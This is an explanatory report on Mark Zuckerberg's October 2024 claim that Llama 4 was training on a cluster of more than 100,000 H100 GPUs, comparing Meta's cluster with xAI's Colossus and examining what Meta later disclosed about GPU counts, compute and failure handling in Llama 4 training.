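# Mark Zuckerberg's October 2024 claim that Llama 4 was training on more than 100,000 H100 GPUs

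## What Zuckerberg said and what it claimed

Llama is a family of large language models that Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has released since 2023. Such models are trained on enormous amounts of text using thousands of specialised chips at once, and by 2024 the leading AI companies had begun to compare themselves by how many of those chips they could use together. On 30 October 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, told investors that the company was training Llama 4 on a cluster "bigger than 100k H100s or bigger than anything that I've seen reported" for other companies.

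Zuckerberg made the claim in his prepared remarks on Meta's quarterly results call. In the company's transcript, *Third Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2024), it appears in a short passage about Llama. He said Llama 4 was "well into its development" and that he expected the smaller models to be ready first, early in 2025. He also promised new modalities (kinds of input and output besides text), stronger reasoning and more speed. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, then said Meta expected capital spending of $38–40 billion for 2024 (the earlier range had started at $37 billion) and significant growth in 2025. The written results release, Meta (2024), gives the same spending figures but does not mention the cluster.

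The analysts' questions brought out nothing more about the cluster, so everything the public learned about it that day came from one sentence. No analyst asked where the cluster was, how many chips it had or how Meta was using it. When Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked about future uses of Meta's assistant, Zuckerberg replied that he was deliberately holding back on what Llama 4 would be able to do. Ross Sandler of Barclays came closer to the subject, asking how fast Meta could build infrastructure on the scale of hundreds of billions of dollars. Zuckerberg answered only that the infrastructure team had added more capacity during 2024 than the company had hoped for in January.

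### Chips, clusters and training jobs

The H100 was Nvidia's main chip for training AI in 2023 and 2024. It is a graphics processing unit, or GPU, a processor that does many simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia's datasheet lists 80 gigabytes of memory and a power draw of up to 700 watts. At that maximum, 100,000 H100s would draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling or networking.

A cluster is a set of GPUs on a network fast enough for them to work on one task. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper on the previous generation, describes a cluster of 24,576 GPUs. Each server holds eight GPUs, and each rack holds two servers. The cluster has eight pods, each made up of 192 racks, or 3,072 GPUs, that can all communicate at full speed. The network between pods has roughly a seventh of the capacity that full-speed traffic would need, so Meta's engineers arranged the work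 to keep most of the communication inside a pod. There is no agreed standard for how good the connections must be for a large collection of GPUs to count as a single cluster.

A training job is one run of the training program, and it may use all or part of a cluster. In a large job, groups of GPUs process different pieces of text and synchronise their results after each step, so all of them wait for the slowest. *Inside Prometheus*, an account of Meta's current and much larger cluster, notes that a problem on a single host can slow or stop the entire job (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026). Making 100,000 GPUs train one model is therefore much harder than owning them. Companies also use their GPUs for other work. In June 2024, Meta described dozens of clusters of varying sizes that ran thousands of training jobs a day for hundreds of teams (Meta, 2024).

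Pre-training is the first and usually the longest stage in making a language model. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a huge body of text. Later stages teach it to follow instructions. Engineers measure the computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that pre-training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model of the Llama 3 generation, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure Meta published.

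People cared how many GPUs a company had mostly because of scaling laws, the observed patterns in how models improve as the compute used to train them grows. Meta relied on these laws for Llama 3. Its researchers trained a series of small models, the largest with a budget of 10²² FLOP, and used them, together with older Llama 2 models, to forecast how a model with 3,800 times that budget would score on ARC Challenge, a test of reasoning. The forecast was only slightly too low. If quality follows compute, and compute is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and the length of the run, then the number of chips is the one factor a company can announce before it has a model to show. Nearly everyone was also buying the same chip, so the counts looked comparable. Meta explained the commercial logic when it presented its clusters in early 2024: "To lead in developing AI means leading investments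 in hardware infrastructure."

The GPU count does not show how long a training job runs, how much of each chip's capacity it uses, or how good the data are. The Llama 3 paper lists data alongside scale as a factor in model quality.

### Where Meta started from

That announcement described two clusters of 24,576 H100s each. One used a form of Ethernet and the other used InfiniBand, a rival networking technology common in supercomputers, because Meta wanted to find out which would suit even larger clusters. Converge Digest, a trade publication, dates the expansion to this size to 2023 in its report on a later talk by a Meta engineer. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on the Ethernet cluster, using at most about 16,000 GPUs, two thirds of the cluster.

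A cluster of 100,000 H100s would be four times as large as either of these, and a job that filled it would be six times as large as any that Meta had described for a Llama model. Meta had already had trouble scaling up. When it first ran its large clusters, communication between the GPUs reached between 10% and 90% of the available bandwidth, while small clusters reached more than 90% without special effort. Changes to the job scheduler, the network routing and Nvidia's communication software closed the gap. It also became very difficult on large clusters to find the one faulty GPU that was holding up a job. Meta said that it was preparing PyTorch, the software framework underneath its training programs, for jobs on tens or even hundreds of thousands of GPUs, which suggests that its engineers were anticipating something like the October cluster months earlier.

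On the previous earnings call, on 31 July 2024, Zuckerberg had told investors that Llama 4 would probably need "almost 10x more" compute than Llama 3 (Meta, *Second Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call*, 2024). One of Meta's existing clusters, running without a break at the speed Meta achieved for Llama 3, would have needed about 450 days to do that much work. Meta wanted to release Llama 4 in 2025, so it needed a bigger cluster, and in October Zuckerberg announced that it had one.

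### Three claims in one sentence

Zuckerberg's sentence contains three claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false:

- Meta had a cluster larger than 100,000 H100s.
- Nobody else had reported a larger one.
- Meta was training the Llama 4 models on it.

Zuckerberg gave only a minimum size for the cluster, since "bigger than" 100,000 H100s could mean 101,000 or 200,000. The unit is also slightly uncertain, because Meta sometimes used the H100 as a measure of computing capacity. For example, it planned to own 350,000 actual H100s by the end of 2024, as part of a fleet with total computing power equal to nearly 600,000 H100s. The natural reading is still that the cluster consisted of H100s, but his wording would also fit a mixture of chips with the same combined power.

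Zuckerberg's claim about rank was more guarded. He compared Meta's cluster only with what he had seen reported, so neither a competitor's secret machine nor a published figure he had missed could prove him wrong. The obvious candidate for a rival was Colossus, the cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI. Taken as strict logic, the odd "or" in the middle of his sentence would make the statement true if either half were true. People rarely talk that way, so he was more likely restating the point in stronger terms, roughly "or, to put it another way", and most listeners understood it as "and".

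The claim about Llama 4 is the easiest to over-read. Training models "on a cluster" of a given size could mean running one job that fills it, one job on a third of it, or several jobs side by side for different members of the family. The earlier Meta job used two thirds of a cluster. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Meta is using more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 AI GPUs*, published the same week, presented the size of the cluster as the number of chips training Llama 4. Zuckerberg had not said how many chips were training Llama 4, and Meta published a number only later.

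An outsider could have checked very little of this on the day. Zuckerberg named no site, so there was no building to photograph or power connection to look up. The circumstantial evidence mostly supported the claim. Meta, on its way to 350,000 H100s, had enough chips for a cluster of 100,000, and Li mentioned on the call that a batch of servers had arrived late in the third quarter, although she did not say what they were for. The present tense also gave the claim some weight, because the usual warning at the start of the call, that actual results may differ from forecasts, did not cover it, and a chief executive who misstates a present fact to investors takes a legal risk.

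One document gave reason to doubt the claim. On 15 October, fifteen days before the call, Meta (2024) published an engineering post on its new hardware with the sentence "Today, we're training our models on two 24K-GPU clusters." Together those clusters had 49,152 GPUs, less than half the number Zuckerberg described on the call, when he said Llama 4 was already well along. The post may have covered only clusters that Meta had already made public, or the new cluster may have only just come into service, but a reader in October 2024 could not have told which.

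### What 100,000 H100s could deliver

If the whole cluster worked on a single model, which is a generous assumption, the compute it could supply would be the number of GPUs times the peak speed of each, times utilisation (the share of that peak the job actually uses), times the running time in seconds.

The peak speed needs some care. NVIDIA's datasheet lists 1,979 TFLOP/s, or trillion operations per second, for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, but with an asterisk. A footnote in an earlier edition, NVIDIA (2024), explains that such figures assume sparsity, a technique that skips part of the calculation where the model's numbers are zero, and that the speed without it is half as high. Ordinary pre-training does not use the technique, so the relevant peak is about 989 TFLOP/s. For utilisation there is Meta's own record: Llama 3.1 405B ran at 38–43%, and at about 400 TFLOP/s per GPU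 in its main configuration on 16,384 chips. Take 40%, and a run of 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is nine times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, close to the "almost 10x" of July. The number of chips accounts for only part of the increase. At 400 TFLOP/s per GPU, the Llama 3.1 run amounts to about 67 days of uninterrupted work on 16,384 GPUs. Going to 100,000 GPUs multiplies the compute by six, and the rest comes from the assumption that the job runs half as long again. The result moves a good deal with the assumptions, as these variations on the same calculation show:

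| GPUs in the job | Utilisation | Days | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 40% | 100 | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 9.0 |
| 100,000 | 30% | 100 | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 6.7 |
| 100,000 | 40% | 60 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 5.4 |
| 50,000 | 40% | 100 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 4.5 |
| 24,576 | 40% | 100 | 8.4 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 |

Of the three assumptions, 40% utilisation looks the most optimistic. Meta's utilisation fell two percentage points when it went from 8,192 GPUs to 16,384, because it kept the total amount of text per step constant and each group of chips had less to do between synchronisations. A job six times larger would lose more utilisation this way and have more breakdowns. But the H100's peak speed with 8-bit numbers is twice its 16-bit peak, and Meta had mentioned 8-bit training as a possibility. A successful switch could have made up for a lot of the lost efficiency.

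Someone who listened to both calls could reasonably have expected the largest Llama 4 model to receive five to ten times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, if Meta gave it most of the cluster for two or three months. Zuckerberg had not promised that. The models he expected in early 2025 were the smaller ones, and nothing in either call implied that their training runs would be close to this size.

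## Whether Meta's cluster was larger than xAI's Colossus

Meta's cluster was larger by the published chip counts. In a September 2025 engineering post, Meta said its cluster had 129,000 H100s, 29% more than the 100,000 that Elon Musk had announced for Colossus, xAI's cluster in Memphis, Tennessee. But Musk gave his figure eight weeks before Zuckerberg's claim, and Meta gave its figure almost a year after it, when Colossus had already doubled in size.

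Meta's case rests on how much work it did to build the cluster. It had sized each of its 24,576-GPU clusters to use all the power in one data centre building, so a much larger cluster needed several buildings. Meta usually puts up five or more identical buildings on a single site. It emptied five that were running live services and filled them with H100s, "all in a matter of months". Meta's *Networking at the Heart of AI* (2025) repeats the figure of 129,000 H100s. In a talk summarised in Converge Digest's *AI Infrastructure Summit* (2025), Yee Jiun Song, a vice-president of engineering at Meta, said the company moved the existing workloads elsewhere, dug trenches for new fibre, quadrupled the network's capacity and designed robots to move the racks. Oladimeji's *Meta Deploys Nvidia Clusters Across Five Data Centers* (2025) reports that Song called taking the buildings down "extremely expensive".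 According to Converge Digest, the cluster was the largest AI cluster in the world when it launched.

xAI was first, and it was far more public about it. On 2 September 2024 Musk wrote that his team had brought a "100k H100 training cluster online" over the weekend, 122 days after starting. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus*, quotes the post, which also promised 200,000 GPUs within a few months, 50,000 of them H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory). On 28 October, two days before Zuckerberg's call, NVIDIA (2024) called Colossus "the world's largest AI supercomputer" and added that xAI was already doubling it.

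NVIDIA sold chips to both companies, so it knew more than most. But its press release was an advertisement for Spectrum-X, the networking equipment inside Colossus, and Meta had probably bought its switches elsewhere. TipRanks' *Meta to soon get 100,000 GPU cluster too, The Information says* cites analysts at Evercore ISI who thought the likely supplier was Arista, an NVIDIA competitor. Meta had also not yet announced its cluster, so NVIDIA's statement is good evidence that Colossus was the largest cluster anyone had made public by 28 October, but weak evidence that it was larger than Meta's.

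### When Meta's cluster was ready

Meta's post gives no month for the 129,000-GPU cluster. Converge Digest's summary dates it to 2023, and Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* repeats that date. The date is almost certainly a mistake, probably taken from the two 24,576-GPU clusters Meta built in late 2023. Meta described those two as among the largest in the world that year, which would be odd if it also had one five times the size. Measured AI's own timeline also puts clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs in 2024–2025.

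TweakTown's *Meta nearly finished with 100,000+ NVIDIA H100 AI GPU cluster* cites a report from the technology news site The Information, made before the call, that Meta was putting the "final touches" on the cluster and could complete it by October or November. This is consistent with Meta's engineering post of 15 October, in which the company was still training on its two older clusters. If both were accurate, the new cluster came into service in the second half of October, perhaps only days before Zuckerberg mentioned it.

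Meta's cluster probably did not have all 129,000 of its H100s running by 30 October 2024. TipRanks' summary of the same report describes a cluster "a little bigger than 100,000 H100s". Wccftech's *Meta's Catalina Pod AI System Couples NVIDIA's Blackwell GB200 NVL72*, which covers a later hardware presentation, describes Meta as running 100,000 GPUs "just last year" and continuing to add more. Zuckerberg's wording also fits, since a chief executive boasting about size would have had little reason to stop at "bigger than 100k" if 129,000 were in operation. Everyone may have been rounding down, but no published evidence shows that all 129,000 were running that day, so the safest figure is the one Zuckerberg gave.

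### Whether Colossus had the power to run

xAI had the chips before it had the electricity. In July 2024 the site, a former appliance factory, was getting 8 megawatts from the grid through a substation that could carry up to 50, according to the notes that the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood keeps on the cluster. xAI had asked for 150. The research group Epoch AI tracks the site through satellite images, permits and company statements, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) puts the power needed for 100,000 GPUs at 139 megawatts. On that basis the original grid supply could have run fewer than 6,000 of them.

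xAI made up the difference with gas generators. Early reports counted 14 of them at 2.5 megawatts each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries* (2025). Together with the 8 megawatts from the grid, that makes 43 megawatts, enough for about 31,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's estimate for 11 August is close to this, at 25,000 GPUs and 35 megawatts. To run 100,000 by the start of September, xAI would have needed nearly 100 megawatts more within three weeks. That was possible. Lockwood records at least one 16-megawatt turbine at the site, and six of those would have closed the gap. No outsider seems to have counted how many were there that month.

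In September, The Information wrote that Musk might be "overstating how many of the GPUs are actually operating" as one cluster, and that no other company had managed to link 100,000. Semafor quoted those doubts on 27 September but reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that xAI had run all 100,000 chips at the same time that week. This is the best evidence that Colossus was fully running before Zuckerberg's call, although it depends on unnamed sources. It also suggests that not all the chips had run together when Musk announced on 2 September that Colossus was "online". A report by the investment firm BOND says Colossus ran its first job across all four of its halls on 30 August, but that job may not have used every chip.

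The grid connection came much later. On 7 November, eight days after the call, the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplies the region, approved 150 megawatts for the site, according to Saad's *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement* (2024). The city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, had requested the power, and the board had to vote because TVA policy requires it for any load above 100 megawatts, according to the Memphis Flyer. E&E News' *TVA backs Elon Musk plan to power 'world's largest supercomputer'* called the vote the last major regulatory hurdle and noted that turbines on the site were meeting part of the demand. In January 2025 the city utility was still working on the request, which required a new substation at xAI's expense, according to Fortune's *xAI could have power problems in Memphis* (2025).

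None of this shows that the chips were idle in October, because xAI could run turbines without TVA approval. Some of the better evidence that the chips were in use comes from xAI's opponents, who had no interest in making the cluster look impressive. On the day of the vote, the Southern Environmental Law Center's *TVA dismisses community concerns, approves power agreement for controversial xAI facility* (2024) reported concerns that the site was already worsening the air in nearby neighbourhoods.

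Meta avoided most of these difficulties because its five buildings already had power and cooling. It also escaped the scrutiny xAI faced. Colossus had a street address, a utility file and angry neighbours. It also had a filmed tour in late October, though Kennedy says in *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster* that Supermicro, which supplied many of the servers, paid for it. The location of Meta's cluster was given only as "somewhere" in the United States. The power question therefore counts against xAI mainly because outsiders had no way to examine Meta's power supply as they could xAI's.

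### One cluster or five buildings

Colossus stood in one building and Meta's cluster in five, so the ranking also depends on what counts as a single cluster. Si, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs*, a Meta paper on the software that moves data between GPUs, describe how the company joined the five together. The network has four levels:

| Where the other GPU is | Delay, compared with the same rack |
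|---|---|
| Same rack | 1 |
| Another rack in the same AI zone | 7 times |
| Another AI zone in the same building | 15 times |
| Another building | 30 times |

An AI zone is a group of racks behind a shared layer of switches, much like the pods of the Llama 3 cluster. Another layer of switches joins the zones within a building, and each building's top layer connects directly to the top layer of every other building. The delay grows because a message passes through more switches and longer cables. ZenML's *Scaling AI Network Infrastructure for Large Language Model Training* (2025), a summary of a talk by two Meta network engineers, says that up to 3 kilometres of fibre separated one GPU from another.

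According to the same summary, each building had four halls with two AI zones per hall, except that one hall in the first building held storage and other supporting servers. That left 38 zones. At the Llama 3 size of 3,072 GPUs per zone, they would have held about 117,000 GPUs. To reach 129,000, the zones must have averaged about 3,400 GPUs, which is within the range of 2,000 to 4,000 that ZenML gives.

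In Meta's cluster, sending data to another building took longer than sending it to the next zone, but the links between buildings were no more oversubscribed. A network is oversubscribed when the GPUs could send more traffic than the links can carry. The ratio was 1:2.8 both between zones and between buildings, so the links could carry about 36% of the traffic the GPUs could produce at full speed. In the Llama 3 cluster, the links could carry only a seventh.

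That suits some kinds of traffic much better than others. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Meta, describes a method that keeps each working copy of a model inside one zone or building, because its GPUs need to exchange data constantly and with little delay. The copies compare results only at the end of each training step, when the longer delay between buildings is acceptable. The researchers tested the method on 98,000 GPUs, so the network could support one job on that scale, at least by then.

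Colossus held its 100,000 GPUs in four halls under one roof, which contradicts another claim by Salpekar and colleagues, that a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs "inevitably spans" several buildings. The halls were connected by an Ethernet network with three tiers of switches. NVIDIA, which sells the networking equipment, says that the network sustained 95% of its possible data throughput, compared with 60% for standard Ethernet at that scale. Its figures do not break down delay or oversubscription by level, so they cannot be compared with Meta's to determine which network was better. Shorter cables should have helped xAI. Lockwood mentions a rumour that the four halls were not designed to work as one system, but BOND's account of a job running across all four is evidence against it.

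People compare clusters to learn how many chips can work on one model, so sharing a network matters more than sharing a building. By this standard, Meta's five buildings were one cluster, although communication with its farthest GPUs was slow. If a cluster has to fit in one building, Colossus was far larger, because each of Meta's buildings held only about 26,000 GPUs.

In *Largest AI Data Center*, Cottier (2026) of Epoch AI starts the record for the largest single AI data centre with Colossus in August 2024 and does not name Meta's 129,000-GPU site among the later holders. Epoch AI may not have found the site, as its data covered about 26% of the world's AI computing capacity as of March 2026, although the group looked for the largest sites first. The omission is probably not due to how Cottier defines a single data centre, since he names Prometheus, Meta's newer cluster, which also spreads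 across several buildings.

### Google, Microsoft and OpenAI

The largest unreported systems of late 2024 would most likely have belonged to Google or to Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing. Google is hard to rank by H100s because it trained its Gemini models on its own chips, called TPUs, and has spread training across several data centres. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) set Google apart for this reason in *xAI's Colossus 2*, when they called Colossus the largest "single-coherent cluster" in full operation in September 2025. In late 2024, Google could have been using more computing power on one model than either Meta or xAI without appearing in a ranking by H100s.

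Some people who followed the industry thought it likely that Microsoft had been running a cluster of about 100,000 GPUs since May 2024. If so, Colossus was not the first of that size, and Meta's lead over Microsoft could have been small or nonexistent. Cottier's record has no Microsoft site ahead of Colossus, and he believes his data captures most of the record-holders from 2024 onwards. But the same data appears to have missed Meta's cluster, which makes it weaker evidence that Microsoft had no such site. These possibilities don't contradict Zuckerberg's claim, because he compared Meta's cluster only with what he had seen "reported", but the evidence doesn't establish that Meta had the largest AI cluster in the world.

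### How long the lead lasted

On 28 October, two days before the call, the doubling of Colossus was unfinished. Musk wrote that day that it was "Soon to become a 200k H100/H200 training cluster in a single building", in a post reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk is doubling the world's largest AI GPU cluster*. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* says the doubling took 92 days but not when it began, and gives the total as both 200,000 and 180,000 GPUs. BOND counts the 92 days from the end of August, which puts completion at 30 November 2024. Epoch AI dates the full 200,000 to 17 February 2025, when xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs. Tom's Hardware also says February.

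February is the better supported date for 200,000 working GPUs, since it comes with a report of the chips in use, while BOND's earlier date depends on an assumed start date. If xAI had added GPUs at a steady rate from 30 August to 30 November, Colossus would have passed 129,000 in late September, a month before Zuckerberg spoke. A steady rate is unlikely, because NVIDIA was still describing Colossus as a 100,000-GPU system on 28 October, but some of the new chips may well have been on site by then. On 30 October, Meta's cluster was larger than the reported size of Colossus. It is less certain that it was larger than the actual size, and any such lead lasted three and a half months at most. It probably ended sooner, because Colossus only had to pass 129,000 GPUs to overtake Meta, and it was on its way to 200,000.

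## Whether Llama 4 was trained on 100,000 GPUs

Meta very probably ran a training job under the Llama 4 name on about 100,000 GPUs, but there is no good evidence that this job produced any model Meta released. The largest number Meta has given for a named Llama 4 model is 32,000 GPUs. The answer therefore depends on whether one reads Zuckerberg's sentence loosely, to mean that Llama 4 jobs each used some part of the cluster, or strictly, to mean that a single job used all or nearly all of it.

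### Behemoth and its 32,000 GPUs

On 5 April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a much larger third, Behemoth, which was still training. All three are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. Each token therefore uses only a small fraction of the model's parameters, called the active parameters, while a dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Behemoth has 288 billion active parameters out of nearly two trillion.

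Meta's announcement of the three models, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reports that Behemoth's pre-training used 32,000 GPUs, each running at 390 TFLOP/s. This is the best evidence against the strict reading. Meta was advertising its most powerful model and would have had strong reason to mention 100,000 GPUs if it had been using them to train it.

The same figure supports the loose reading. A job on 32,000 GPUs was too large for either of Meta's older clusters, which had 24,576 GPUs each and used different kinds of network. It was also too large for one building of the new cluster. Unless Meta had another large cluster that it never described, it trained Behemoth across at least two of the new cluster's five buildings.

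Meta has not disclosed how many tokens Behemoth processed. The announcement mentions an overall data mixture of more than 30 trillion tokens without tying it to a particular model. If one assumes 30 trillion for Behemoth, the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives:

6 × 288 × 10⁹ × 30 × 10¹² ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is 1.4 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, well short of the "almost 10x" that Zuckerberg had forecast in July 2024. At 390 TFLOP/s per GPU, that much compute takes 37 million GPU-hours.

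For the two released models no such assumption is necessary, because Meta's official model card lists about 5.0 million GPU-hours for Scout and 2.4 million for Maverick. The table converts all three totals into days of uninterrupted running:

| Model | GPU-hours | Days on 32,000 GPUs | Days on 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 5.0 million | 6.5 | 2.1 |
| Maverick | 2.4 million | 3.1 | 1.0 |
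| Behemoth, assuming 30 trillion tokens | 37 million | 48 | 15 |

Training both Scout and Maverick would have taken 100,000 GPUs about three days. A cluster of that size could have supplied 377 million GPU-hours in the 157 days between Zuckerberg's call and the release of the two models. The released models account for 2% of that, and Behemoth would bring the share to about 12%. Experiments, abandoned runs and other teams' work presumably took up much of the rest.

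Scout and Maverick were also too small to make good use of 100,000 GPUs at once. Beyond a certain batch size (the amount of text per training step), larger batches bring little benefit. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), a Meta paper on training across several buildings, puts that limit at tens of millions of tokens for recent models. Scout and Maverick each have 17 billion active parameters, so at Behemoth's speed per GPU, 100,000 GPUs would process a batch of 20 million tokens in about a twentieth of a second. They would then have to synchronise across all five buildings before the next batch. Meta almost certainly trained both models on far fewer GPUs, although it has not said how many.

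### The evidence for 100,000

In August 2025, two Meta engineers, Saif Hasan and Omkar Salpekar, gave a talk called "Scaling Llama4 Training to 100K" at a Meta engineering conference. Their abstract in the conference agenda (@Scale, 2025) describes Llama 4's pre-training as growing exponentially, "with 100K GPUs used, a 6x increase from its predecessor." Llama 3.1 405B used at most 16,384 GPUs, and six times that is 98,304.

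Hasan and Salpekar worked on the problem and stated this plainly, but they did not name the model or say how long the job ran. They also wrote in the present tense, four months after the release of Scout and Maverick, and described researchers as still "experimenting" with ways to start such large jobs faster and keep them running through failures.

At the same conference, Rohit Puri and Hany Morsy, also of Meta, spoke about the network. According to ZenML's summary of their talk, Llama 4 training began on 32,000 GPUs and grew to about 100,000 "in the same workload". If so, that would explain both of Meta's numbers. But the summary is second-hand and gets Morsy's first name wrong, so it is weak support for such an important detail. Li and colleagues confirm part of it. Citing the same talk, they write that Llama 4 training "reached 100K+ GPUs across data center buildings", and they add that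 Meta has been running jobs of that size successfully "since Llama 4 pretraining". They do not say that one job grew from 32,000 GPUs to 100,000.

Si and colleagues give an intermediate figure, reporting how much memory their communication software saved in "Llama4 pre-training on 64K GPUs". They also mention production runs on up to 100,000 GPUs. Elsewhere they call the same measurements "llama4-like", so the 64,000-GPU job may have been a trial.

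These accounts are not independent, because they all go back to Meta's infrastructure staff and several people worked on more than one of the papers. Still, these engineers had direct knowledge of the jobs and no obvious reason to invent one in technical papers about its problems. The strict reading is therefore likely to be true of some job at some time.

### Why a larger job is harder to keep running

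When a GPU fails in ordinary synchronous training, engineers or automated tools replace the faulty server, and all the GPUs reload the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and resume training from it. A larger job has more parts that can fail and takes longer to restart.

Salpekar and colleagues describe how this worked on a job of about 32,000 GPUs, which spent 95–97% of its time on training. They do not name the model, but it had two trillion parameters and was divided into experts, which fits Behemoth. They counted 678 unexpected interruptions, and 78% of all interruptions came from hardware. GPU memory was the most common cause, accounting for 155 interruptions.

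The hardest failures to trace were those where a chip produced wrong numbers without reporting an error. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of the two trillion jumped by more than ten million. Such numerical faults caused 37 interruptions, all traced to seven servers, and finding the cause took from several hours to several days.

The interruption count also gives a rough check on Behemoth's compute. The job averaged 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or about nine a day for 4,000 servers, so 678 interruptions correspond to about 74 days. If this was Behemoth and it ran at the published speed throughout, it would have processed about 44 trillion tokens and used 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. The calculation depends on several assumptions, but it shows that the figure of 30 trillion tokens could be substantially wrong.

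According to Salpekar and colleagues, a job on 100,000 GPUs fails every 18 minutes, and a synchronous restart takes up to 10 minutes. A 10-minute restart leaves eight minutes of training in every 18, or 44%, which they call "unacceptable". The calculation leaves out the training done since the last checkpoint, which the job has to repeat.

With these figures, tripling the number of GPUs would have given Meta only 1.4 times as much training. A job on 32,000 GPUs with 96% effective training time does the work of about 31,000 GPUs that never fail, and a job on 100,000 GPUs with 44% does the work of 44,000.

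But the 18-minute figure is open to question. Salpekar and colleagues call it an estimate in one place and "production data" in another, and it is much shorter than their failure rate for the smaller job suggests. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has 12,500 servers. At the smaller job's rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, it would have about 29 interruptions a day, or one every 50 minutes.

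Llama 3 provides another comparison. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting training performance, cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected failures in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. Scaled up in the same way, that comes to one failure every 30 minutes. The table shows how much the choice matters if each restart takes 10 minutes. The second and third rows are this report's own calculations and assume that failures rise in proportion to the number of GPUs:

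| Basis for the failure rate | Time between failures at 100,000 GPUs | Effective training time |
|---|---|---|
| Salpekar and colleagues' figure for 100,000 GPUs | 18 minutes | 44% |
| Llama 3 job, scaled up | 30 minutes | 67% |
| 32,000-GPU job, scaled up | 50 minutes | 80% |

Failures may well rise faster than the number of GPUs. A job spread over several buildings depends on more network equipment, and some software faults appear only at very large scale. Si and colleagues found that beyond 64,000 GPUs, the system silently dropped some connections that GPUs tried to open at start-up. The 18-minute figure could also come from a new cluster whose faulty parts Meta had not yet removed. Without a breakdown of the failures at 100,000 GPUs, 44% is best taken as a pessimistic case.

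The restart time is better supported because Meta measured it in large-scale tests. Finding replacement GPUs could take up to five minutes, though keeping spares ready shortened this considerably. The first training step after a restart took several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step. Setting up communication between the GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

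Si and colleagues report a better result for that last stage. They write that it took more than four minutes on 96,000 GPUs with NVIDIA's standard communication software, and that their own version was up to 11 times faster, which would cut it to little more than 20 seconds. Salpekar and colleagues also used a customised Meta version when they measured their 200 seconds. The two results may cover different work, since the elevenfold gain applies only to creating the initial group that contains every GPU. Si and colleagues also tested start-up on ordinary servers imitating GPUs, so their best result may not come from a real training job.

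### Training through failures

Meta responded by restarting one working copy of the model, or replica, at a time instead of restarting everything. It used the method that Salpekar and colleagues developed, which also keeps each replica within one zone or building. The replicas stay identical because they combine their gradients (the adjustments each has calculated for the model's parameters) at the end of every step.

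When a GPU fails, only its replica shuts down, and the others continue with a smaller batch. The failed replica restarts with new hardware and copies the model's current state from a healthy one while the others train the next step. It has done no work on that step, so it sends a gradient of zero. The combined gradient then updates every replica in the same way, and the recovered one rejoins without making the others wait.

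Salpekar and colleagues tried this on 98,304 H100s, divided into 12 replicas of 8,192 and spread over four buildings. The job ran at about 450 TFLOP/s per GPU, as fast as it did without the new method. They then shut down one replica. The remaining 11 resumed after about three minutes at the same speed per GPU, and the lost replica later rejoined.

From this test they estimate an effective training time of 80%. In each 18-minute cycle, all 12 replicas train for eight minutes, everything stops for three, and 11 of the 12 train for the remaining seven:

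(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 ≈ 80%

The formula printed in the paper has 11/18 in place of 11/12, which would give 68%, but this is clearly a misprint.

The three-minute stall is a bigger problem for the estimate. It covers only the failure, and the job lost about another 100 seconds when the replica rejoined. Counting both delays gives 72%. Salpekar and colleagues traced about 90 seconds of the first delay to a bug and to a system that smooths out sudden changes in power use. They found fixes for both, which should bring the total back to about three minutes, but they had not repeated the test. They planned to repeat it "when 100K GPUs are available for training again", which suggests that jobs of this size were not routine for them.

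The full-scale test was also short, and they ran it only once. To test whether losing replicas harms the finished model, they had to use 256 GPUs and much smaller models, and they saw no lasting difference. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARe*, also treat restarts as the main obstacle above 100,000 GPUs. They propose giving GPUs overlapping portions of the data so that other servers can cover for one that fails, but they tested this only in simulation.

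### Which model used 100,000 GPUs

The 98,304-GPU test used a dense model with several trillion parameters, whereas the three models Meta had announced, Scout, Maverick and Behemoth, are all mixture-of-experts models. Li and colleagues based their simulations on the settings of a real 100,000-GPU job, which they call a production run, and they describe the simulated workload as dense. This suggests that the real job also trained a dense model. However, the methods they list for Meta's jobs that span buildings include one for distributing experts, so at least some of those jobs trained mixture-of-experts models. Behemoth's job, which probably needed two buildings, could explain why that method is listed.

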